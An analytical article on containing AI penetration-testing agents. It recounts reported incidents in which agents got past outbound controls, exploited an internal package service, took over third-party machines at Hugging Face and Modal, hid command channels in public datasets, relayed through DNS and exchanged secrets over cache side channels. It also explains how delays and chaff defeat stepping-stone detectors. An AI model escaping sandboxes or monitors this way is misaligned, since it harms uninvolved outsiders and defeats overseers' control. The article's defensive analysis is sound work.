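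OpenAI, by contrast, says that Astra stays within security boundaries and its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better over a large body of ordinary work and worse in a scenario that evaluators designed around a known failure. AISI also ran Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have noticed the simulation and acted differently.

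The scenario is still the relevant one for an operator whose allowlist includes a code-sharing site such as GitHub.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Some operators want their agent to move through networks without permission. Anthropic described one case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

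That work included lateral movement, in which Claude tried stolen credentials on one internal system after another and mapped which accounts gave access to which systems. If those systems were closed to the internet, as internal databases usually are, the connections must have come from machines the group had already compromised.

People approved the main decisions: the change from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the choice of data to take. The campaign therefore shows what an agent can do for an operator who wants it to spread, but does not show whether an agent would spread against its operator's wishes.

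Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, details such as network addresses and file fingerprints that help other defenders recognise the same attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. The AI may therefore have succeeded at less of the work than it attempted.

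### The package service at OpenAI

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 more closely matches the problem of the edge, because OpenAI had tried to confine its agents. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in developing working attacks on software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran in containers (isolated software environments) without direct internet access. They could install software through an internal package service, which corresponds to the package mirror in the running example.

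On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then exploited weaknesses in the package service to make it send requests to outside addresses. The package service violated the second condition for the wider guarantee because it could be compromised and could also reach the internet.

Once outside, agents found access tokens that Hugging Face's users had exposed online. They used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. The agents posted commands in a public Hugging Face dataset rather than sending them to the workers directly. The workers fetched the commands and uploaded the results to the same place, so the control channel looked like ordinary use of a popular website.

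Agents also took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as an outbound relay. (Modal says its own platform was not compromised.) The agents later stole credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, enrolled the container in the VPN, and copied private source code over that connection.

The table shows what could be observed on each network, inferred from the routes in OpenAI's report and the fact that every relay opens its own connection.

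| Route | At OpenAI's edge | At the receiving network |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation machine directly to the internet | A refused attempt to contact an outside address | Nothing |
| Through the package service to Hugging Face | The package service connects to Hugging Face | OpenAI's package service connects |
| Through the package service and the Modal container to another site | The package service connects to the container | The container connects |
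| Through the package service and the Modal container to Hugging Face's private network | The package service connects to the container | A member of Hugging Face's own VPN connects |
| Through a public dataset to the compromised workers | A connection to Hugging Face's public site, or to another relay | Hugging Face's workers use a dataset on its own site |

The refused attempt was the only one in which both the machine running the agent and the agent's intended destination were visible at OpenAI's edge. Hugging Face did find the name of OpenAI's package service during its investigation, which shows that a relay can leave a useful trace. But the two companies connected their cases only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two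 of those credentials in response to its own breach.

### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was scanning other machines for open ports. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and established that agents were using the package service as a network pivot and a place to leave messages for one another. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

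It continued until the agents' heavy use knocked out the package service late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, revoked the password all the agents had shared, and blocked the routes the agents had exploited. The first few attempts to reach outside addresses through the new version failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC) agents got back onto the internet through another previously unknown flaw. The repairs had fixed particular weaknesses but left in place a service that agents could reach and that could reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment and restricted outbound access more broadly.

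The monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, but the decision that followed was wrong. The tool had detected traffic between machines inside the research environment. A log of refused connections at the edge would not have recorded that sweep, because none of its packets were addressed to machines outside the environment.

In an earlier episode on 26 May, agents working on an unrelated research task reached the web through a cache that OpenAI provided for controlled browsing. One used a stranger's exposed token to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, and five minutes later an agent ran a Google search through it. Within another 15 minutes, agents had set up a second relay through the first. They did not need a compromised machine for any of this. An allowlist that permits a hosting service also permits whatever its customers run there, including a relay set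 up by an agent with an account. OpenAI has no evidence that the episode contributed to the July intrusion.

### What an authorised intrusion would change

The agents at OpenAI had no permission to attack the package service, Hugging Face or the Modal customer, and they had to find unknown flaws in their operator's own infrastructure to get a relay. In the running example, the client has hired the operator to break into H3, so the agent gets a relay by doing its job. In that respect, an authorised intrusion can provide a way around the edge more easily than the incident suggests.

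The incident may overstate how readily an ordinary agent would take that route. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and both ran with reduced safeguards. The agents also shared credentials and methods through their improvised message board, so one agent's discovery could help many others. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This finding comes from the company whose models were responsible, and even if it is right, some attacks would remain.

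The exercises added to the pressure, because 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model and some of those may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had unintentionally put its agents in the position that Caldwell and colleagues created deliberately, where they could succeed only by breaking the rules. An operator may do the same to an agent by asking it to retrieve the customer database and forbidding it to leave H1 to H8.

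The incident is a single case, with no comparison run with different controls. The experiments also lack such a comparison. Singer and colleagues varied the attacking system and its language model, and Caldwell and colleagues varied the instructions. A direct test of an edge allowlist would run the same agent on the same closed network with and without the filter. The network would need one forbidden machine that the platform could contact directly without the filter, and another that only a victim could contact. Caldwell and colleagues propose a similar use of ScopeBench, in which evaluators keep the model fixed and vary the controls around it.

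Based on the network diagram, a working filter should end all direct contact with the first machine. How often the agent would reach the second is harder to predict, because the filter might change what the agent tries. On 9 July, the agent at OpenAI turned to the package service after the outbound controls had blocked its direct connection. If other agents respond to a block in the same way, an allowlist could reduce direct attacks on outsiders but make pivoting more common.

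## What the edge can infer about relayed traffic

If a blocked connection can push an agent towards pivoting, the operator needs a way to notice when it pivots. The edge filter can't detect where H3 forwards traffic, but relaying might still change the traffic between the platform and H3, for instance by slowing replies. An operator who recognised these changes could stop the run without knowing which machine the agent had reached.

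Security researchers have studied a similar problem, stepping-stone detection, since 1995. A stepping stone is a machine that passes on an intruder's session. Detecting one means finding a connection into the machine and a connection out of it that carry the same session.

### Matching the ends of idle periods

Zhang and Paxson (2000), in *Detecting Stepping Stones*, based their method on the pauses in people's typing. About a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the previous one. When an intruder types into a chain of logins, each keystroke travels along the first connection and a moment later along the next, so the connections fall silent and become active again almost together. The method ignores the contents of packets and therefore works on encrypted sessions:

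1. Treat a connection as idle once it has carried no new data for 0.5 seconds. The idle period ends with the next packet of data.
2. Count two idle periods, one from each connection, as a match if they end within 80 milliseconds (ms) of each other. The same connection must become active first each time, because a relay can't forward a keystroke before receiving it.
3. Divide the number of matches by the number of idle periods in whichever connection has fewer. The result must be at least 0.3.
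4. Require several matches in a row, to rule out coincidence. Two are enough if both connections touch the suspected relay, and four if other machines may lie between them.

For example, suppose the connection into H3 has 40 idle periods and the connection out has 50. If 18 idle periods match across the two, the ratio is 18/40 = 0.45. The pair passes if the matches also include a long enough consecutive run.

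Zhang and Paxson tested their timing method on unencrypted logins so they could check its results against the text. A search for shared text found 23 stepping-stone pairs among 3,831 connections in a day's traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The timing method found 21 of them with no false alarms, and the two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds. In five and a half hours of traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, the text search found 47 pairs. The timing method found 42 of those and 32 more, which the researchers read and confirmed were genuine.

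Requiring consecutive matches greatly reduces false alarms. When Zhang and Paxson looked for chains with hidden machines in the middle, requiring four matches in a row produced no false alarms on the Berkeley data, while accepting a single match produced 2,486.

Researchers had expected a stepping stone to be a strong sign of an intruder, but they found more than 100 a day at Berkeley, virtually all of them legitimate. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley. Correctly detecting that a machine is relaying traffic is therefore little evidence that anything is wrong.

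### Delay and junk packets

An intruder can defeat the 80 ms rule by having the relay hold each packet slightly longer than that, a delay that someone typing would hardly notice. The intruder can also make the two connections look different by adding chaff, which is junk packets that the relay creates or discards.

Donoho and colleagues (2002) showed that delaying packets can disguise relayed traffic only to a limited extent, assuming the intruder will tolerate only a certain maximum delay. If that maximum is two seconds, individual packets no longer line up, but a busy minute on one connection still coincides with a busy minute on the other. Using wavelets, which separate fast variations in a signal from slow ones, they showed that the slow variations stay correlated. In principle, a detector can match the two connections if the session lasts long enough.

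Blum, Song and Venkataraman (2004) worked out how many packets the detector needs. If the relay forwards every packet within the maximum delay, and at most p packets can arrive in that time, then the number of packets that have entered the relay minus the number that have left is always between 0 and p. For two unrelated connections, the difference behaves roughly like a random walk, which after n steps is typically about √n from where it started. The difference therefore takes on the order of p² packets to leave that range and show that the connections are unrelated. A few hundred packets may be enough if p is 10, but the detector needs something like a million if p is 1,000.

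Blum and colleagues' proof also limits the probability of flagging an unrelated pair of connections. Chaff weakens the method because every junk packet that enters the relay and doesn't leave permanently adds one to the difference in packet counts. They calculated how much chaff an intruder would have to send to escape detection, so the method makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. *Detecting Encrypted Interactive Stepping-Stone Connections* notes that all results of this kind assume a limit on the attacker's ability to alter the traffic.

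### Only one side of the relay

These methods compare the traffic entering a relay with the traffic leaving it. Zhang and Paxson could do this because they monitored a site's link to the internet, and traffic that an intruder relayed through one of the site's machines crossed that link twice, once entering and once leaving. The agent's session crosses the operator's edge only once, on its way to H3, so the operator has nothing to compare it with.

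The client is better placed to observe both connections. Both cross its own edge if H3 attacks the unrelated company, but only the first does if H3 attacks the customer database. To observe the second connection in that case, the client would need a monitor on H3 or on the internal network.

Detectors vary widely in how well they work, even when both connections are visible. In *Tracing the Chain*, Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026) trained a neural network, ESPRESSO, to recognise related connections from the size and timing of their packets. They simulated at least 10,000 chains for each of five kinds of tunnel, with one to three relays per chain, and kept 1,000 of each kind for testing. The table gives the share of related pairs that ESPRESSO detected when its false alarms were limited to at most one in 100,000 unrelated pairs.

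| Tunnel | Both connections on the same host | Relay chain across a network |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | 91.8% | 71.0% |
| Plain TCP connection | 100% | 100% |
| ICMP (network test messages) | 96.6% | 71.4% |
| Name lookups | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| A random choice at each hop | 79.0% | 17.4% |

The limit on false alarms has to be strict because intrusions are rare. Mathews and colleagues imagine a network with a million pairs of connections an hour, ten of which belong to intrusions. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs would raise about 10,000 false alarms an hour. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms an hour, alongside about seven real detections if the intruders used SSH, or about two if they mixed their tunnels. Changing the training raised the network score for mixed tunnels to 41.3%.

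Delaying packets reduced detection far more than adding junk packets, or chaff. When the researchers doubled the number of packets in the SSH sessions with chaff, detection across a network fell from 71.0% to 49.6%. When they also delayed a quarter of the packets by up to a second, it fell to 16.8%, and when they delayed three quarters, it fell to 0.4%. This is compatible with the result of Donoho and colleagues because theirs concerns long sessions, while ESPRESSO examines at most 36 seconds of each connection.

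The reported false-alarm rates may also be too low, as Mathews and colleagues acknowledge. Every unrelated pair in their data came from two simulated chains, and none came from the web browsing, backups and database queries common on real networks.

In an earlier comparison, *Evading Stepping-Stone Detection with Enough Chaff*, Clausen, Gibson and Aspinall (2020) found similar weaknesses in other detectors. They tested eight methods on a common dataset of 90,000 connection pairs. Several did worse than their inventors had claimed even without any attempt at evasion, and none could reliably detect a stepping stone once the attacker added suitable chaff.

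### The gap between acknowledgement and reply

Another method needs only the traffic on one side of the relay. TCP, the protocol that carries most remote logins and much web traffic, makes the receiving machine acknowledge the data it gets. If H3 is relaying a session, H3 acknowledges each packet from the platform, but the reply comes from the machine at the far end. Yung (2002) proposed comparing how long the acknowledgement and the reply take to arrive. A quick acknowledgement followed much later by the reply suggests that the data travelled beyond H3.

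Suppose the acknowledgement reaches the operator's edge after 20 ms and the reply after 95 ms. Something beyond the trip to H3 took 75 ms. The table gives some possible causes, with made-up but realistic times.

| What H3 does | Acknowledgement | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a simple request itself | 20 ms | 21 ms |
| Spends 75 ms building a web page | 20 ms | 95 ms |
| Relays to the unrelated company, a 75 ms round trip away | 20 ms | 95 ms |
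| Relays to the customer database in the same building | 20 ms | 22 ms |
| Relays to H4 in the same building | 20 ms | 22 ms |

The gap combines distance and processing time, and neither identifies a destination. An attack on a third party and an ordinary slow page both produce the same 75 ms gap. The attack on the database, which is the breach the operator most needs to notice, produces almost no gap because the database is so close to H3, and it looks just like the permitted attack on H4.

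Yung's method suits typed sessions because a remote machine needs almost no computing time to send back a typed letter, and a long session provides thousands of measurements. The monitor can use the shortest gaps, which mostly reflect distance. Even so, H3 may briefly delay its acknowledgement to send it with the reply, which removes the gap. If the client has put a CDN in front of H3, the CDN's server acknowledges the packet and forwards the request, so an ordinary visit to H3's website looks like a relayed session.

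Later methods based on the same kind of delay have similar trouble. Clausen and colleagues found that these methods detected long chains better than short ones. In the running example, a single relay is enough to reach the database. One method worked best on local networks, while two others improved with longer round trips, so an operator would have to choose among them without knowing the client's network well.

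Mathews and colleagues tried a neural network here too. It uses the size, direction and timing of a connection's packets to estimate how many machines lie on each side. Its estimate for the machines further along the chain was correct for 89% of SSH samples and 77% of samples with mixed tunnels. This is promising because an operator could run such a model at its own edge. But all the samples came from relayed chains, so these figures don't measure how often the model would mistake an ordinary visit to H3 for a relay. Even a correct count would not distinguish H4 from the database.

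### Orders in place of keystrokes

Agents usually send whole commands rather than single keystrokes. An agent may send H3 one command to survey its neighbours, wait three minutes and receive a page of results. The gap would look the same at the edge if H3 had spent that time searching its own disk.

Methods that compare both sides of H3 would also work poorly, because one incoming command can start forty short outgoing connections, none of which carries the incoming session. Zhang and Paxson recognised this case and suggested looking for a long-idle machine that starts making outgoing connections just after accepting an incoming one. That could work for a neglected test server, but H3 runs a website and is rarely idle.

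Timing methods are more likely to work when the agent uses H3 as a SOCKS relay, because a monitor has many short exchanges to measure. These exchanges are fairly similar to the traffic that Mathews and colleagues simulated, in which data goes out, an answer returns and a pause follows. But the researchers modelled their simulated bursts on SSH traffic from a hacking competition at DEF CON 25, so their results are only indirect evidence about AI agents.

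The theory from the early 2000s also relied on human impatience. A person at a keyboard won't put up with a ten-second wait after every letter, which keeps p small. An agent can wait ten seconds or an hour. But an agent that has merely misread the contract has no reason to hide. It will probably send its traffic as fast as the network allows, in which case the results for undisguised sessions apply.

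### The edge log beside other records

The operator can also look for pivoting in records that don't depend on timing. The operator's software can log the agent's commands on the platform before encryption hides them, and the client may have a log of the connections that H3 opens.

| Record | What the operator learns from it | What it leaves out | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge log | Refused direct attempts, and the times and amounts of traffic exchanged with H3 | Every connection that starts at H3 | For a direct attempt, as the filter blocks it. For a relayed one, after the contact at best |
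| The agent's orders | What the agent told H3 to do, and often why | Targets that H3 selects for itself, and what an uploaded program does later | Before the contact, if something checks each order before sending it |
| Activity on H3 | The address and time of each onward connection | Whether the agent or the website prompted it, and anything the agent has deleted | Usually once the connection has begun |

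These records are most useful together. Suppose H3's log lists a connection to the database at 14:02. The website may have opened it to look up a customer's order, but if the agent's commands include one to query that database at 14:02, it is fairly clear that the agent caused the connection. The edge log contains neither the connection nor the command, only some encrypted traffic to H3 at about that time.

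The operator could make the match more reliable by marking the agent's traffic. Mathews and colleagues describe watermarking, in which a device delays or drops packets in a pattern that a detector can still recognise after a relay has forwarded them. The edge filter could add the pattern, and the client could look for it in H3's outgoing connections. But the pattern may not survive if H3 acts on orders instead of forwarding packets, and somebody must again monitor those outgoing connections.

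Of the three records, only the record of orders can be used to foresee a relayed contact, and only if a person or program interprets the orders correctly. The operator should store this record outside the platform, where an agent with administrator rights can't edit it.

Someone must then act on the warning. At OpenAI, a correct alert on 27 June 2026 led staff to identify the pivoting, but they let the run continue. An operator with a single agent can stop on weaker evidence than the owner of a network with a million connection pairs an hour, because a false alarm only pauses the test. Five unnecessary pauses a day may be acceptable for the sake of catching one real pivot, so even a rough sign, such as a sudden change in H3's reply times, can justify stopping the agent and reading its orders.

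However, pausing the agent based on reply times cannot prevent the first contact. If H3 has relayed a packet to the unrelated company, the reply that reaches the edge after 95 ms came from that company. Stopping the agent then may prevent a break-in, but the agent has already contacted a machine outside the permitted set, which the wider guarantee was supposed to prevent.

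## Placing the limit where relayed traffic passes

To prevent the first contact, a control must stop H3's packet before it reaches the next machine. A firewall around the targets can do this, and the software that opens the connection for the agent can do it within limits. The operator can also close the onward routes from its own package mirror and name server, so the agent has nothing on the operator's side to relay through.

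### A gateway around captured machines

Researchers who study intruders faced this problem more than twenty years ago. They built honeynets, which are networks of computers set up for intruders to break into while the researchers watch. An intruder who takes over one of the computers may use it to attack somebody else. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer research group, described its precautions against this in its *Know Your Enemy* series of papers. It called them "data control" and gave them priority over recording what the intruder does.

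All of a honeynet's traffic passes through a gateway whose rules are roughly the reverse of an ordinary firewall's: intruders can get in easily but can send only a little out. Early gateways counted each machine's outgoing connections and blocked any beyond a fixed limit. Later ones set separate limits for different protocols and added a program that compared outgoing packets with known attacks. The program could drop a matching packet or change a few of its bytes so that the attack arrived but failed.

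The researchers let some traffic out because an intruder who can't connect to anything soon leaves. That compromise would work less well for a penetration tester. With an allowance of, say, 15 connections a day, H3 could not scan the internet, but it needs only one connection to attack the customer database. Comparing packets with known attacks doesn't help against a new attack, which an intrusion agent may well devise. The Honeynet Project presented data control as a way to reduce the risk to outsiders and did not claim to eliminate it.

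*GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a stricter gateway for the GQ "farm", a set of machines deliberately infected with malware. Much malware does nothing interesting until it contacts its controllers, so the researchers couldn't just disconnect the farm. Whenever an infected machine opens a connection, the gateway queries a separate containment server, which applies that machine's policy and returns a verdict. The table lists the verdicts, with an invented use for each if H3 were behind such a gateway.

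| Verdict | What happens to the connection | Possible use in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | It goes where the machine meant it to go | H3 attacks H4 |
| Limit the rate | It goes through slowly | H3 surveys H4 to H8 without overloading them |
| Drop | It goes nowhere | H3 attacks the payment processor |
| Redirect | It goes to a different machine | H3 queries a copy of the customer database that contains invented customers |
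| Reflect | It ends at a "sink" server inside the farm, which accepts and records it | H3 tries to send mail to a stranger |
| Rewrite | The gateway changes its contents on the way | H3 sends a file and the gateway removes the program inside it |

Each policy started by blocking or reflecting nearly all traffic. The researchers ran the malware, examined what it tried to do, allowed only traffic that they understood and that the malware needed, and ran it again.

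Their paper covers six years of building and running the farm. In that time, the strict default caught behaviour nobody had written a rule for. Machines infected with Storm, a program best known for sending spam, began trying to plant code in other people's websites, and those connections ended at a sink server. Under a looser rule, the researchers let another spam program, Waledac, send a test greeting to one of Google's mail servers and receive a reply, an exchange that looked harmless. Their addresses then appeared on a blacklist of infected machines, although no spam had left the farm.

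If the client put its hosts behind a gateway like this and forwarded their connections only to permitted machines, the condition for containment would hold whatever the agent did on H3. No other control gives as strong a guarantee, but this one requires the cooperation of whoever runs the targets' network. The gateway must cover every link. If it were placed only at the client's internet connection, it would stop attacks from H3 on the unrelated company but not on the database. Membership in a shared private network needs its own rule, since the encrypted packets might otherwise look like ordinary traffic to a known partner.

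An agent could take over the gateway, which is itself a computer next to a hostile machine, and rewrite the policy. The client should therefore manage the gateway over a connection that H3 can't use. Even a secure gateway that limits only outgoing connections doesn't protect people who download a file that the agent has altered on H3's website.

A live test also has to keep working for legitimate users, which the infected machines in GQ's farm did not have. H3's website has to query the real database for real customers. The agent's query can come from the same address, go to the same port and use the same password as the website's, so the gateway cannot reliably redirect one and forward the other. If it redirects both, customers get data about invented people. The client can avoid this by building a duplicate of H3 for the test and connecting it to the copied database.

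### Services with no way out

A gateway around the targets doesn't affect the operator's own package mirror and name server. OpenAI had to redesign this part of its network after its agents reached Hugging Face through a package service in July 2026. Most of the public information about the new design comes from OpenAI.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it aimed to prevent an agent that compromises one workload or supporting service from thereby gaining access to the internet or to other internal networks. A workload is a job such as a training run or an evaluation. The company had removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A significant number of workloads were still paused, and OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research.

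According to the technical report OpenAI published later that month, high-risk workloads may have neither direct internet access nor transitive access, which means reaching the internet through another machine, as the agents had done through the package service. These workloads may use only a service that supplies stored web content. Two separate layers of network controls enforce the limits, one at the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's code runs) and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still contact, and adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening a new route out.

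Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each had a one in ten chance of letting an agent through and the failures were independent, both would fail one time in a hundred. If both layers permit the same flawed service, the agent can use it to get through both, and the second layer adds no protection.

OpenAI's August aim is also weaker than the wider guarantee. It covers an agent that compromises one workload or service, while the wider guarantee has to hold even if the agent takes over everything it can contact, one machine after another. The technical report comes closer, with a goal of "minimal, if any, paths outward" even after an agent has taken over an entire cluster.

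The July intrusion also shows why a short allowlist is not enough if one of the approved destinations fetches pages on request. According to OpenAI, one workload had a public screenshot service load a page that collected data from other sites. The service returned an image of the result, and the workload read the data from it. An operator who had approved the screenshot service as harmless would have given the workload a relay to much of the web.

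The new arrangement failed on 20 September. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. OpenAI's search tool didn't help, and the agent couldn't reach search engines directly. It then found that the environment's name server forwarded queries to the outside, and used them to question a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this in under 15 minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. The company has since added blocks at two independent layers and limited the name server to approved domains and record types.

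This relay survived two months of hardening, which is worrying because restricting the name server is routine advice. The mistake is easy to make, though, because operators think of the name server as background infrastructure.

OpenAI paused frontier training, had teams of its own agents attack copies of its infrastructure, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the offline environments and the attacks on them. The company had blocked most outbound connections from its training environment but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services that gave limited internet access. OpenAI says it has patched the software, tightened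 network restrictions and informed the vendors.

ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI describes the overall result more favorably, saying that its agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy to exploit but visible. Visible routes are acceptable only if the response is fast enough, and the response on 20 September was too slow.

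The agents also got out of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep jobs separate. In one experiment, models in separate virtual machines exchanged secrets through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the machines shared. One model altered the cache's contents, and the other timed its own reads. Such indirect signals, which Lampson described in 1973, could let agents coordinate after their operator has cut every network connection between them.

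There is little outside confirmation of OpenAI's changes. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings of its investigation, but that is different from testing the network it built afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, before the changes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the research groups METR and Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, found several new flaws, and had not verified the fixes. OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside assessors, but their work concerns alignment, training and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

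None of these reviews tested the new network isolation. Other organisations have confirmed that some of the flaws OpenAI's agents found are real, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression library. Diario TI reports that the makers of Node.js, which includes the library, credited OpenAI's researchers and issued a fix, and that the security company Imperva then exploited the flaw. This supports OpenAI's claim that its tests were serious, but the number of flaws they missed is unknown.

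In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and may try just as hard to find holes. Her argument is stronger for services that must stay connected than for those with no outside connection, because a better agent may find new flaws in the connected services' software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxing as only one measure, alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

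The operator in the running example has an easier job than OpenAI because its agent needs only two services. The operator can fill the package mirror before the test and then disconnect it from everything except the platform. The name server can answer from a fixed list. An agent that took over either service could connect from it only back to the platform, and the operator needs nobody's permission for this setup. But closing these routes does nothing about H3, which the client's network still connects to forty other machines.

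### Checking the next destination

To limit the agent's use of H3 without changing the client's network, the operator has to control the software through which the agent uses H3. In Singer and colleagues' experiments, a command server kept track of compromised machines and handled the relaying. Suppose the operator runs such a server outside the agent's control, and the agent has no other means of using H3. To attack the customer database, the agent must ask the server for a connection through H3 to 10.20.0.25. The server receives the final destination before encryption hides it, so the server can refuse the connection before H3 sends anything.

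The server needs a reliable record of what the client has authorised. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* proposes a signed authorisation token. The token names the client, the operator and the engagement, lists the permitted hosts and address ranges, and sets the most forceful action allowed and the start and end times. Before each action, the software is supposed to verify the signature and the time, and to check that both the token and the local settings allow the target and the action. Local settings can narrow what the token permits but never widen it, so a message on H3's website claiming that the supplier is also in scope has no effect.

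A scope guard then applies two kinds of limit. The hard scope is a list of hosts that starts with the run's target, and discovering another host doesn't add it to the list. The soft scope sets finer limits, such as read-only areas, forbidden methods, and maximum rates.

As built, the token relies on a secret that the signer and the checker share, so an operator who can check a token can also forge one. This matters if the client and the operator later disagree about what the client approved. The paper recommends that the client sign with a private key that the operator never holds.

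The paper's author, Joas Antonio dos Santos, develops the software he tested. The software handled altered and expired tokens correctly, but it scanned an unauthorised main target because one path through the program never checked that target against the token. Checking the target before the run starts would fix this.

Relayed traffic may take another unchecked path. Dos Santos lists future tests, including redirects, DNS records that change mid-run, and addresses in unusual notations, but none in which a compromised host contacts the next machine. A guard that treats every command sent to H3 as an action against H3 would approve all of them, since H3 is in scope. To block the onward connections, it would have to extract the destination from each command, and Dos Santos acknowledges that the software only partly confines commands that the agent writes itself.

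An address alone may not identify that destination either. Many organisations use the same private ranges, so 10.20.0.25 could be the customer database when the agent connects through H3 and a stranger's printer when it connects through a machine at the supplier. Each entry on the server's list should therefore include the victim through which the agent may connect.

The operator can also put the check on H3. After the agent breaks in, it installs a program, written by the operator, that opens connections only to addresses in the token. The program can work even when the platform is off. If the token expires at six in the evening, the program will refuse to open connections for a task the agent scheduled for midnight.

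Both versions of the check apply only to traffic that passes through them. If the agent can run its own code on H3, that code can open a connection without going through the operator's program or the command server. With administrator rights, the agent can also delete the program. The operator could prevent most of this by restricting the agent to a fixed menu of operations, such as reading a file, listing accounts or connecting to an approved address, but the agent could then no longer improvise. The restriction would not cover the break-in itself, because an exploit often works by making H3 run the attacker's code before any program is in place there to restrain it.

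A consenting client can strengthen the check by configuring H3's operating system to block the account that runs the website from connecting to anything except the database. An agent that controlled only that account would have to obey the rule, but one that gained administrator rights could remove it.

These checks are therefore useful mainly against mistakes. If an agent misreads the contract and requests a connection to the supplier, the check refuses it, and a person can review the request before anything happens. But an agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle will look for a way around it, as the one at OpenAI did when the outbound controls blocked it.

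Even then, the server's log is more informative than the edge log because it records each requested destination. Dos Santos's software protects its log by adding a digest to every record, a short code calculated from the record before it. If anyone deletes or alters a record, the next digest no longer matches. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate every digest, so the operator should regularly store the latest one elsewhere.

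### A closed range

An evaluator who owns every machine on a cyber range can use all of these controls. The safest design has no physical or wireless route out. If the exercise needs an outside world, the evaluator can imitate one with sink servers and stored web pages, much as GQ did for malware. The agent can then pivot anywhere on the range, which is usually what the evaluator wants to measure. A command server adds little protection here, but its log can show how the agent moved between machines.

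The main danger is that the range isn't actually closed, which OpenAI says was the case at Irregular. Testing connections only from the attack platform could miss a route out, because a practice target might have one that the platform lacks. The evaluator should try to contact an outside machine it controls from every host on the range, and repeat the test after each change to the network.

### A consenting client

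The client in the running example can filter H3's connections, but it must still be able to run its business. In the version with 65 unauthorised machines in reach, limiting H3 to the customer database left all 65 reachable. If the client also stops the database from opening connections, the database is the only unauthorised machine that remains reachable.

To bring the number to zero, the client could withdraw the real H3 from the test, block the other seven hosts from contacting it, and supply a duplicate that uses a copied database. The agent may attack the copy as well. The duplicate must have no link to the real internal network, or these steps will be wasted. This arrangement also protects the website's visitors.

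A client may not want to pay for a duplicate, and a test on a copy can miss a fault that exists only on the real machine. The next best arrangement is a temporary firewall rule that lets H3 connect only to the database and lets the database send only replies, with written permission to attack the database. The client doesn't need its supplier or payment processor to agree, because it can close its own end of those links. If it can't close them during business hours, the operator can still refuse relayed connections at its command server, but the client should know that this is a weaker guarantee.

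The operator can also give the agent credentials with fewer privileges or forbid it to delete data, but these measures limit what the agent does on a machine, not which machines its traffic can reach.

### A foreign network

Suppose a state service has legal authority to break into a foreign ministry's mail server. The ministry has not consented, so the service can't ask it to filter the server's outgoing connections. The service could try to take over the router at the ministry and add filtering rules there, but that would be another intrusion, with its own risk of damage or discovery, and the router might belong to a contractor.

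The service also can't ask the ministry for a network map, so it doesn't know which machines the agent can reach or how many of them belong to uninvolved parties. The same contractor may run mail for a hospital, or the server may have a private link to an embassy in a third country. The agent could discover such a link only by using it or by finding a description of it on a compromised machine.

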